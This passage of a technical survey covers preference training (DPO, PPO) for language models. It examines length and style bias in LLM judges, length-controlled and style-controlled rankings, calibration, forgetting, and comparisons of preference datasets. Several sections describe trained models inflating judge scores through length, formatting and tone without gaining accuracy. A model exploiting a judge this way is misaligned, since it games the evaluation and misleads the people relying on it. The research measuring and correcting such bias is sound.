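Length can also affect the test itself, even if training has not exploited it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for this by estimating what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

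Here $\theta$ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length, and the function $\tanh$ limits the effect of very large differences. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each question. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all the questions when $\Delta$ is set to zero.

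Here is a made-up example with one question of average difficulty, so the last term is zero. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.8 before and after preference training, and training changes the model's answer from one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's to one standard deviation longer.

| | SFT model | After preference training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength, $\theta$ | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Length term, $0.8 \times \tanh(\pm 1)$ | −0.61 | +0.61 |
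| Ordinary win rate | $\sigma(-1.41)$ = 20% | $\sigma(0.41)$ = 60% |
| Length-controlled win rate | $\sigma(-0.8)$ = 31% | $\sigma(-0.2)$ = 45% |

The ordinary win rate rises by 40 points and the length-controlled win rate by 14, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain in this example is due to length.

Controlling for length can remove a large gap in win rate. One version of Mistral was trained with DPO and picked the best of 16 answers to each question. Its ordinary win rate was 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its answers were more than twice as long. After length control, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

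Controlling for length also makes the test harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

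In the same experiment, asking six models for as much detail as possible, instead of using the standard prompt, raised their length-controlled win rates by at most 5 points. DPO raised Tülu 3's by 19 to 23 points, much more than the request for detail did for any of those six models.

The length-controlled win rate is still only an estimate. If a model writes longer answers to questions it handles well, the regression may attribute some of their quality to their length and correct too much. It may also correct too little, because Dubois and colleagues limited the size of $\phi$ to stop developers from exploiting the correction by shortening their models' worst answers.

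### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) extends the same idea to human votes and to formatting. LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena, already ranked models with a Bradley–Terry regression. It added variables for the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. It divided each difference by the total for both answers, so that a gap of 20 tokens matters more between short answers than between long ones, and then put the variables on a common scale.

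LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If these are effects per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists would win just under 51%. The formatting coefficients are small partly because formatting overlaps with length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, and when LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111.

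With all four features controlled, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leading model stayed the same. Style thus noticeably affected people's votes, but it was not the main factor. Later, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone to the controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

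These rankings compare finished models, not the same model before and after preference optimization. The regression also has trouble separating style from quality. For example, LMSYS notes that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more accurate.

### Judges that care more about tone than facts

Preference training can increase a model's use of formatting as well as the length of its responses. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that adding list-heavy or bold-heavy examples was enough to bias a reward model toward that formatting, even when they made up only 1.4% of its training data. DPO on pairs chosen by that reward model then made the trained model use the formatting more. A reward model trained without the added examples also had this effect to some extent.

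Normalizing for length doesn't solve this problem. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined DPO pairs in which one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. A length-normalized loss reduced the length bias, but bold text and other formatting still made it easy to tell which model had written an answer. DPO can learn these formatting differences instead of whatever makes the chosen answer better.

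In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested what judges penalize on Arena-Hard. They took answers from a Llama 3 8B model trained with SFT and DPO, applied one type of change at a time to all of them, and had GPT-4o mini judge each altered set. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

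The comparison is a little unfair, because a single false statement leaves most of an answer intact while sarcasm affects every sentence. Compressing an answer may also remove useful explanation. Still, if a judge deducts so little for an important error, training on its judgments does little to discourage such errors.

Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness separately. Across models, the overall score correlated almost perfectly with style (0.999), less with correctness (0.88) and only weakly with conciseness (0.11). This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because a judge that likes an answer overall may give it a high mark for style as a result.

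The same paper compares three SFT models before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. Arena-Hard scores rose by 8.1, 22.8 and 4.6 points, while scores on a large set of instruction-following tests changed by +0.7, +1.9 and −2.0, all well within the margin of error. DPO evidently raised the judge's scores without making the models much better at following instructions that can be checked. But clearer explanations would also raise a chat score without affecting those tests, so the lack of improvement on them doesn't show that the chat gains were only cosmetic.

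### Newer judges and human raters

More recent judges differ in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five on answers padded with filler. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored the padded answers (bias scores of 0.44 and 0.40), and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored them less strongly (0.24). GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers (−0.12). When the shorter answer was an incomplete copy of the longer one, all five usually chose the complete answer, so at least GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could distinguish useful length from padding.

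Other results are mixed on whether LLM judges favor longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, with every length-bias score below 0.011, but warns against applying that result to other tasks. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that verbosity still biased all five 2026 LLM judges it tested, although the order of the answers hardly mattered any more. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that medical answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better, even among answers to the same question ranked by the same judge. Using a newer judge therefore doesn't rule out a length effect, which has to be checked on the task at hand.

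Recent studies also find that human raters' preferences are linked to style, though not always to the same features of it. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed votes on Compar:IA, a French site similar to Chatbot Arena. Bold text and a varied vocabulary predicted wins most consistently, and many of the links between winning and length, formatting and language overlapped.

Such features only weakly predict any single choice. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* used patterns in people's first ratings to predict which of two answers from the same model they would later prefer. The predictions, based on relevance and coherence as well as length and formatting, were right 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

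There is also a good argument for counting some style as a real gain. Headings make a long answer easier to scan, a worked explanation is often more useful than a bare result, and people may reasonably prefer a friendly tone. If users want these things, a model that provides them has improved, and controlling for them understates the value of the preference stage. The argument is weaker when the judge is a language model, which may reward padding that a person would find tiresome.

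Even careful experiments have trouble separating the effect of length from that of quality. In 99.3% of the original human comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was also the one designed to be better. The researchers later reversed which answer was longer and asked annotators to judge again. They still could not isolate length bias, because longer answers may contain more useful analysis and rewriting an answer may change its quality.

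### What OLMo 3's developers did about length

Ettinger and colleagues found a large length gap in both kinds of preference data they made for OLMo 3's Instruct models. In a fifth of the pairs judged by GPT-4.1, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the pairs that contrasted a strong model with a smaller, weaker one, it was at least 564 tokens longer. No judge picked the answers in these pairs, so the gap arose because the larger model wrote more.

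For chat and multi-turn conversations, they kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. They did not apply this limit to the rest of the data, since longer answers help with reasoning. They tried several other limits and chose the final checkpoint by weighing scores against length and reading the answers.

Controlling length made answers much shorter but lowered scores on mathematics tests such as MATH and AIME. The team accepted this because the model with shorter, more direct answers almost always did better in its informal tests. After reinforcement learning, the model with length control also scored higher, and its training had been more stable. At 7B, where reinforcement learning allowed only about 8,000 tokens per answer, the team suspects that a concise model used that space better.

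Even with these limits, DPO raised the Instruct models' length-controlled AlpacaEval scores by more than 20 points. Length is unlikely to explain most of the increase, because the team limited it in the chat data and the score corrects for it. Formatting might explain more, since neither the filter nor the score adjusts for it.

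## Why do knowledge scores barely move when other scores rise?

In Tülu 3, DPO raised chat scores much more than MMLU scores and did not raise PopQA scores at all. The most likely explanation is that preference optimization mainly changes which of its possible answers a model gives. Better formatting and more detail can win chat comparisons, but they can't supply a fact the model never learned. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation and found fairly good evidence for it. It is less clear how much of the pattern comes from the tests' scoring rules or from abilities that models lose during training.

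### Re-weighting answers the model can already give

The ideal result of DPO or PPO multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so an answer with zero probability under that model stays at zero, however high its reward $r$.

In practice this limit is less strict than it sounds. Suppose someone asks where a minor painter was born, and the SFT model gives the right town 2% of the time and a particular wrong one 40% of the time. To make the two equally likely, the right answer's reward needs to exceed the wrong one's by only $\beta \ln(0.40/0.02)$, or 0.3 when $\beta = 0.1$. The bigger problem is that nothing in the preference data gives the right town that higher reward. A model can learn from a few thousand pairs to number its steps and then do so on new prompts, but learning one painter's birthplace doesn't help it with another's.

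Even when a pair contains the fact, DPO may not make it probable. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) illustrates this with a prompt that has three possible answers, one chosen and one rejected. SFT on the chosen answer reaches its minimum loss only when that answer has a probability of 100%. The DPO loss goes to zero as the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, even if the chosen answer has a probability of only 10% and the third answer, which appears in no pair, has 90%.

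Researchers can look for re-weighting by sampling several answers to each problem and comparing pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If training only helps a model choose among answers it could already give, pass@1 should rise much more than pass@k at large k.

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to answer questions by writing short logic programs and running them through Z3, which checks whether a set of statements is consistent. Each DPO pair contrasted a correct, well-supported attempt with a failed or poorly supported one. The table shows scores before and after DPO on 7,254 problems, with four attempts at each.

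| Model | Single attempt correct (pass@1) | At least one of four correct (pass@4) | All four correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | 96.0% → 97.0% | 99.5% → 99.8% | 89.2% → 91.7% |
| 9B | 97.2% → 97.7% | 99.7% → 99.8% | 92.3% → 93.4% |
| 27B | 98.9% → 99.5% | 99.9% → 100.0% | 97.1% → 98.6% |

After DPO, the 4B model solved about 180 more problems on all four attempts, but only 17 more on at least one of the four (pass@4). This fits well with the idea that DPO re-weights answers the model could already give. But pass@4 had almost no room to rise, and many of the problems are multiple-choice. Random guessing among four options gives at least one right answer in four attempts 68% of the time.

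Two other studies, however, found higher pass@k after DPO. In *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), a DPO step barely changed pass@1 for Flan-T5-Large, a small model, but clearly raised pass@10. Ettinger and colleagues found that OLMo 3's DPO model had a higher pass@k on AIME than its SFT model, even though its sampling was less random. They concluded that DPO had expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

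A higher pass@k can come from re-weighting solutions that the SFT model could already find occasionally. If the chance of solving a problem rises from 1% to 5% per attempt, pass@32 rises from 28% to 81%. So DPO may be helping with problems that the SFT model almost never solved, which is useful whether or not we call the ability new. None of these experiments isolates factual recall, so they are only indirect evidence about PopQA.

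### Chosen answers with unfamiliar facts

A more direct test is to put new facts in the preference data. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did this by training Llama 2 7B on short biographies of 500 people and testing it on 183 others. It scored the results with FActScore, an automatic measure of the share of claims in a text that a reference source supports. The pretrained model wrote some of the training biographies on its own and others with access to retrieved documents, which made those much more accurate.

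| Model | Correct share of claims | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieval | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the model's own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, preferring the more accurate | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
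| DPO preferring biographies written with retrieval to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Using DPO to train the model to prefer the more accurate biographies made it far less accurate. It wrote 11 more false claims per biography, and slightly fewer true ones, than a model trained with SFT on those biographies. Lin and colleagues think the retrieved material contained information the model lacked, so training encouraged it to write about things it didn't know. The model may have learned to sound as specific as the chosen biographies without learning to get the details right.

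The damage is well established in this setting, but the reason for it is partly conjecture. The two sources of biographies probably differed in style as well, and DPO could have exploited those differences. We also can't tell from the test whether the model learned any facts about the 500 people in the training data.

### Preference pairs that target factual accuracy

DPO on the model's own biographies worked better, raising accuracy from 37.9% to 41.6%. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had found much larger gains earlier, in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They sampled ten biographies for each of 296 people, checked the claims automatically against Wikipedia, and used DPO to favor the biographies with a higher share of correct claims. For 59 people not in the training data, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 70.1% after SFT to 89.5% after DPO. Correct claims per biography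 rose from 12.2 to 17.1, and false ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0.

The additional correct claims almost certainly came from knowledge the model already had, because the training data covered different people. A second version of the experiment, which used no reference text, supports this. It labeled as preferred the biographies whose claims a Llama model repeated consistently when asked about them 20 times. Accuracy still rose to 84.6%, but the number of correct claims fell slightly, to 11.3, so the gain came from leaving out claims that were likely to be wrong.

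The main experiment used the same automatic checker for training and testing, so the model might have learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. Tian and colleagues therefore asked people to check biographies from the Llama 1 version. Human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, which makes this unlikely.

In the main FLAME experiment, Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B with SFT on human-written answers, then with DPO on pairs of answers that the SFT model itself had judged for helpfulness. They also tried DPO on pairs that favored the more factual answer.

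| Llama 2 70B | AlpacaEval win rate against the helpfulness-DPO model | Correct share of claims in biographies | Correct / false claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| SFT, then DPO for helpfulness | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| SFT, then DPO for factuality | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| SFT, then DPO for both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 |

DPO for helpfulness made the model state more facts, both true and false. The same happened on two other sets of factual questions, where the share of stated facts that were correct rose by 3 percentage points on one and fell by 1.5 on the other. Accuracy can therefore change little even when users read many more true and false claims. Someone who wants as many correct details as possible might prefer the DPO model's biographies, but someone who has to check each claim would have eight more errors to find.

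Training on factuality pairs alone reduced the number of false claims but made the model somewhat less helpful than ordinary DPO did. Training on both kinds of pairs kept the improvement in chat and avoided the drop in accuracy.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler way to make this kind of correction. The method labels each answer as factual or not, and swaps the chosen and rejected answers when only the rejected one is factual. It also requires a larger margin when only the chosen answer is factual. Across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, this led to fewer hallucinations than standard DPO. For Qwen3-8B, it reduced the hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%.

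### Differences between the tests

Each question on a test like PopQA asks for one fact, and a model that doesn't know it can't earn the point by explaining itself well. Learning to leave out doubtful claims makes a model's biographies more accurate, but it doesn't raise its PopQA score. Other tests leave more room for improvement. On GSM8K, writing out the steps can prevent arithmetic mistakes. Tülu 3's version of MMLU also asks for reasoning before the answer, and IFEval measures whether a response obeys instructions.

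TruthfulQA may be easier to improve than PopQA because a large model's training data probably contains both the myth behind each question and the correction. Making the correction more likely would be enough to raise the score. This would explain why TruthfulQA rose in Tülu 3 while PopQA did not, but it is a conjecture.

The choice of scoring rule can change whether DPO appears to improve or harm truthfulness. Lin and colleagues scored their 70B model's TruthfulQA answers with BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of word overlap with reference answers. After DPO for helpfulness, the BLEU score fell from 0.37 to 0.03, while the ROUGE score rose from 0.20 to 0.54. They suspect the scores moved in opposite directions because the DPO model gave longer answers.

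One could separate knowledge from presentation by scoring the checkpoints before and after DPO both on the probabilities they assign to the answer options and on their written answers. If only the written-answer scores rose, better presentation would be a good explanation.

Better presentation is unlikely to explain every gain on standard tests. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) applied DPO with Tülu 3's preference data to several SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Scores rose notably on instruction following and reasoning, and they also rose on HellaSwag. Evaluators usually score HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to four given endings, so writing clearer answers can't raise the score.

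### Forgetting, and averaging the weights

Re-weighting can explain flat scores, but some scores fall. Every task uses the same model weights, and the preference loss measures only the answers in its pairs, so an update that improves those answers can damage translation or reading comprehension without raising the loss. Preference data can also shift a model towards the language and format of its examples, which may partly explain Tülu 2's drop on TydiQA.

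Forgetting itself is well tested. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* tracked a 3-billion-parameter model during training on Anthropic's human preference data. The main method sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward-model score, fine-tuned the model on the selected answers and repeated the process. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Commonsense scores improved at first and then declined, so stopping earlier would have avoided some of the loss.

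The researchers compared several remedies, including early stopping, penalties for changing the weights, and training only a small set of added weights. All of them reduced forgetting, but they also reduced the reward. The best trade-off came from simply averaging the weights from before and after preference training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + a\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

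Here $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 that one can choose after training. The method needs no pretraining data. Mixing pretraining text back in, as PPO-ptx does, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data. The researchers suggest that this text covered too little of what the model had learned, because it was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

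Averaging only the first third of the network's layers raised both the reward and the scores on other tasks. The researchers suggest this happens because early layers represent basic features, such as word meanings, that many tasks share. They support this explanation with a simplified mathematical model, but their experiments don't test it directly.

Using different averaging ratios for the early, middle and late layers of Zephyr raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8.1% to 9.3%. The change in win rate is only about ten questions out of 805, so it is better evidence that averaging preserved chat quality than that averaging improved it.

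A model can score lower after SFT and still have the knowledge being tested. In *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to specialize a Llama model in statistics, SFT lowered GSM8K and science scores in two versions of the model, and DPO restored them. A model is unlikely to relearn that much from a DPO run, so SFT had probably made the knowledge harder to use without erasing it. In a third version, however, DPO slightly lowered the GSM8K score.

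### When the chosen answer loses probability

Likelihood displacement could also damage factual recall. A made-up example, based on the analysis by Razin and colleagues, shows why similar answers cause it.

Suppose the model must answer with one word, and it represents each word by two numbers, the first for how affirmative the word is and the second for how common it is as a reply. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1.5, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never", which moves its internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", or (0.5, 1). Most of the words' negative meaning cancels out. Each word's score changes by its dot product with that direction.

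| Word | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No (chosen) | −1 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 0.5 | 60% | 42% |
| Never (rejected) | −1.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = −0.75 | 10% | 2% |
| Yes | 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 1.5 | 30% | 56% |

"No" is now 21 times as likely as "Never", up from 6 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the most likely answer is now "Yes". This example leaves out the changes that real training also makes to the representations of the words.

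Razin and colleagues confirmed the role of similarity on UltraFeedback. They ranked pairs by how similar the two answers' internal representations were, then trained models on separate groups of 512 pairs. The chosen answers' probabilities fell more when the two answers were more similar, and rose when the answers were least similar.

Similarity between the paired answers also explains why training models to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often in these experiments. The models already refused most unsafe requests before this training, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. Adding an SFT term for the chosen answer prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate further.

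Displacement could also happen with facts. If two biographies differ only in the year of birth, DPO might move probability from both years to a third. This is a conjecture, because Razin and colleagues did not measure factual recall. They suspect displacement is often harmless in general chat training, given how often DPO improves benchmark scores.

### Confidence can change while accuracy stays the same

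DPO can make a model's calibration worse without changing its knowledge score. In a well-calibrated model, answers given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. If DPO raises that probability to 95% and the top answers stay the same, accuracy doesn't change, but the model is now overconfident.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the pretrained Mistral 7B with Zephyr-style SFT and DPO versions. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. The pretrained and SFT models were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO model was much worse.

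The loss functions offer a good explanation. If a model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, it can lower its SFT loss by becoming less confident. The DPO loss has no such correction and keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows, even if human judges would often disagree about which is better.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem on multiple-choice questions. The researchers grouped answers by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as the expected calibration error. Three models trained with DPO, including Tülu 3 8B, had errors between 15.6% and 20.1%. The researchers propose that a model trained to favor one answer in each pair also learns to put too much probability on one multiple-choice option. This is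 plausible, but they did not isolate it as the cause. Their fourth model, Vicuna-7B, had an error of 14.2%. They describe it as trained with RLHF, but its developers used only SFT, so preference training isn't the only source of poor calibration.

The damage to calibration is reversible. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers, which lowered Tülu 3 8B's calibration error from 19.5% to 2.4% on similar questions and barely changed its chat win rate. On a separate science test, the error fell from 12.1% to 6.9%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all the model's confidence levels with a single number and requires no retraining, did about as well, with an error of 6.8%.

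## How far does the gain depend on the preference data, and how far on the algorithm?

Preference training does not always improve a model. Early in Tülu 3's development, Lambert and colleagues took an SFT checkpoint with an average score of 55.7 and trained it on UltraFeedback in 11 separate runs, using four methods and various settings. Only two of the runs beat the checkpoint.

| Method | Runs | Average score after training |
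| --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5, 55.5 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8, 52.9 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8, 53.4, 55.2, 55.7, 56.1, 57.3 |

(SimPO is a variant of DPO with no reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, and its loss includes a target for how far the chosen answer should lead the rejected one.)

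The team picked length-normalized DPO after these runs, but they had tried that method six times and ordinary DPO only once. The settings mattered at least as much as the method. Length-normalized DPO scored 57.3 when trained for one epoch and 53.4 when trained for three, with all other settings the same. The ordinary DPO run also lasted three epochs, so with less training it might have beaten the checkpoint.

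Better data also helped. In a later comparison, models trained with DPO on the team's final mix of preference data scored higher than those trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, by 1.8 points at 8B parameters and 3.3 points at 70B.

### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues varied one part of preference training at a time. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model and evaluated the resulting models on 11 tests in six categories: knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Each category counts equally toward the average score.

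They first ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback. Here are seven of them.

| Preference data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT model) | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 (visitors' votes) | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm (human labels) | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
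| SHP-2 (votes on web forums) | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer (human ratings) | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's human labels) | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| Nectar (AI-generated) | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback (mean of four ratings) | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Three of the 14 datasets lowered the average, and six raised it by no more than a point. The worst result came from the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes, mainly because the safety score fell by 34 points. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The same data improved instruction following by 6.5 points, so it would suit someone who cared only about that skill.

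UltraFeedback's lead depends partly on which tests are counted. Half of its 4.2-point gain comes from TruthfulQA, the only truthfulness test, and another third comes from the three instruction-following tests. GPT-4 scores two of those three, and it also produced UltraFeedback's ratings.

Dataset size was a poor guide to quality across datasets. HelpSteer did about as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth as many pairs. Within a dataset, though, size could matter a lot. Cutting the Stack Exchange data from 500,000 pairs to 60,908 lowered the model's TruthfulQA score from 67.4 to 56.2, about where it had been before DPO.

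The team then trained on five of the datasets with both DPO and PPO, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. For PPO, they used the pairs to train a reward model and took the prompts from the same dataset.

| Preference data | Average after DPO | Average after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
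| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO won on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. The best and worst datasets differed by 6.3 points under either algorithm.

On average, PPO outperformed DPO by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning but trailed it by 2.5 in truthfulness. PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems, which may explain some of the reasoning gain. The paper also reports a 2.3-point advantage for PPO in safety, but this comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO lowered safety scores less than DPO did.

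Improving the reward model had surprisingly little effect on PPO's results. In a test where each reward model was used to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, the 13B reward model raised scores by 5.8 points and the 70B one by 10.3. But training with PPO against the 70B reward model instead of the 13B one raised the final average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because GSM8K accuracy went from 53% to 58%. Training the reward models on a wider mix of datasets lowered the final average at both sizes, even though the 13B model trained on that mix had the best score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

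The choice of prompts for PPO mattered when the goal was narrow. With a 70B reward model and the questions from GSM8K's training set, accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 46% to 62%. However, adding math and coding prompts to the general set lowered the overall average by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Ivison and colleagues therefore rank preference data as the most important factor, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and finally the prompts.

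### What makes one preference dataset better than another?

Creating preference data means choosing the prompts, the models that answer them, and the judge that labels the answers. While building Tülu 3's data, Lambert and colleagues tested these choices separately, mostly on the 8B model.

Adding unique prompts improved several scores, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing its existing answers in more ways left the average about the same and slightly lowered scores on DROP, GSM8K and AlpacaEval. Prompts that the model had not seen in SFT worked a little better than ones it had, but with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, adding unseen prompts to the reused ones made the result worse.

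Including answers from the SFT checkpoint also helped, giving a higher average than off-policy pairs alone.

The choice of judge made less difference. Five language models labeled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the DPO models trained on their labels averaged between 56.6 (with labels from Llama 3.1 70B) and 57.3 (with labels from GPT-4o). Even GPT-4o Mini's labels gave 56.9.

Preference pairs targeting mathematics and programming failed to improve those skills and slightly lowered the average score. Pairs targeting exact instruction following worked better. For each of these pairs, GPT-4o relaxed one constraint in a prompt that had several, and an answer to the relaxed prompt served as the rejected answer. The rejected answer was then a reasonable reply that broke one constraint, so the pair isolated the skill of following instructions exactly.

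For another set, the team added constraints to existing prompts and had GPT-4o judge the answers as usual. When they checked the chosen answers with a program, only about 26,000 of more than 66,000 met their constraints. Training on those 26,000 raised the IFEval score by only a point, and the final mix used the unfiltered set.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open preference datasets under the same training settings. The researchers started from two models they had fine-tuned on Tülu 3's SFT data and averaged scores across 14 tests.

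| DPO data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO (a general mix, named after a training method) | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

Tülu 3's data ranked first for both models. It had the advantages of being several times larger than UltraFeedback and of being designed to follow the same SFT data. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Djuhera and colleagues built a selection from all five datasets that was 30% smaller than Tülu 3's and did better on key tests.

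The average can hide large gains and losses on individual benchmarks. Training Llama on the code pairs raised its HumanEval programming score from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. The same data gave Qwen a similar programming gain without changing its science score, so whether a specialized dataset harms other skills can depend on the model.

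Djuhera and colleagues also scored every answer with a separate reward model. In the four general datasets, its scores matched the preference label on only 70 to 80% of pairs. Some of the mismatched labels are probably wrong, but in many of these pairs the two answers may be close in quality. InstructGPT's human labelers agreed with one another at about the same rate.

### Pairs from two weak models

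Tülu 3 used strong models to write answers for its preference data and GPT-4o to judge them. The judging cost about $10,000. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* argues that neither the strong models nor the judge is necessary, because a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it could write itself.

In the paper's simplest experiment, the researchers counted sections with bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally averaged 5.9 per answer, and they trained it on answers that had only two or three.

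| Training | Bold sections per answer |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three sections preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two sections preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with three sections | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model toward the examples, as expected. DPO moved it in the direction that separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones, far past anything in the data, until almost every word was a heading. This is good evidence that weak pairs can push a model beyond both answers, but it also shows that DPO can take a difference in style to a harmful extreme.

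The main experiment applied the idea to Tülu 3 8B. The researchers kept the SFT checkpoint and the preference prompts but replaced all the answers. A small model wrote every chosen answer, and an even smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected answer. The researchers did not use a judge. The averages cover 11 tests.

| Preference pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average after DPO |
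| --- | --- | --- |
| None (Tülu 3 8B SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
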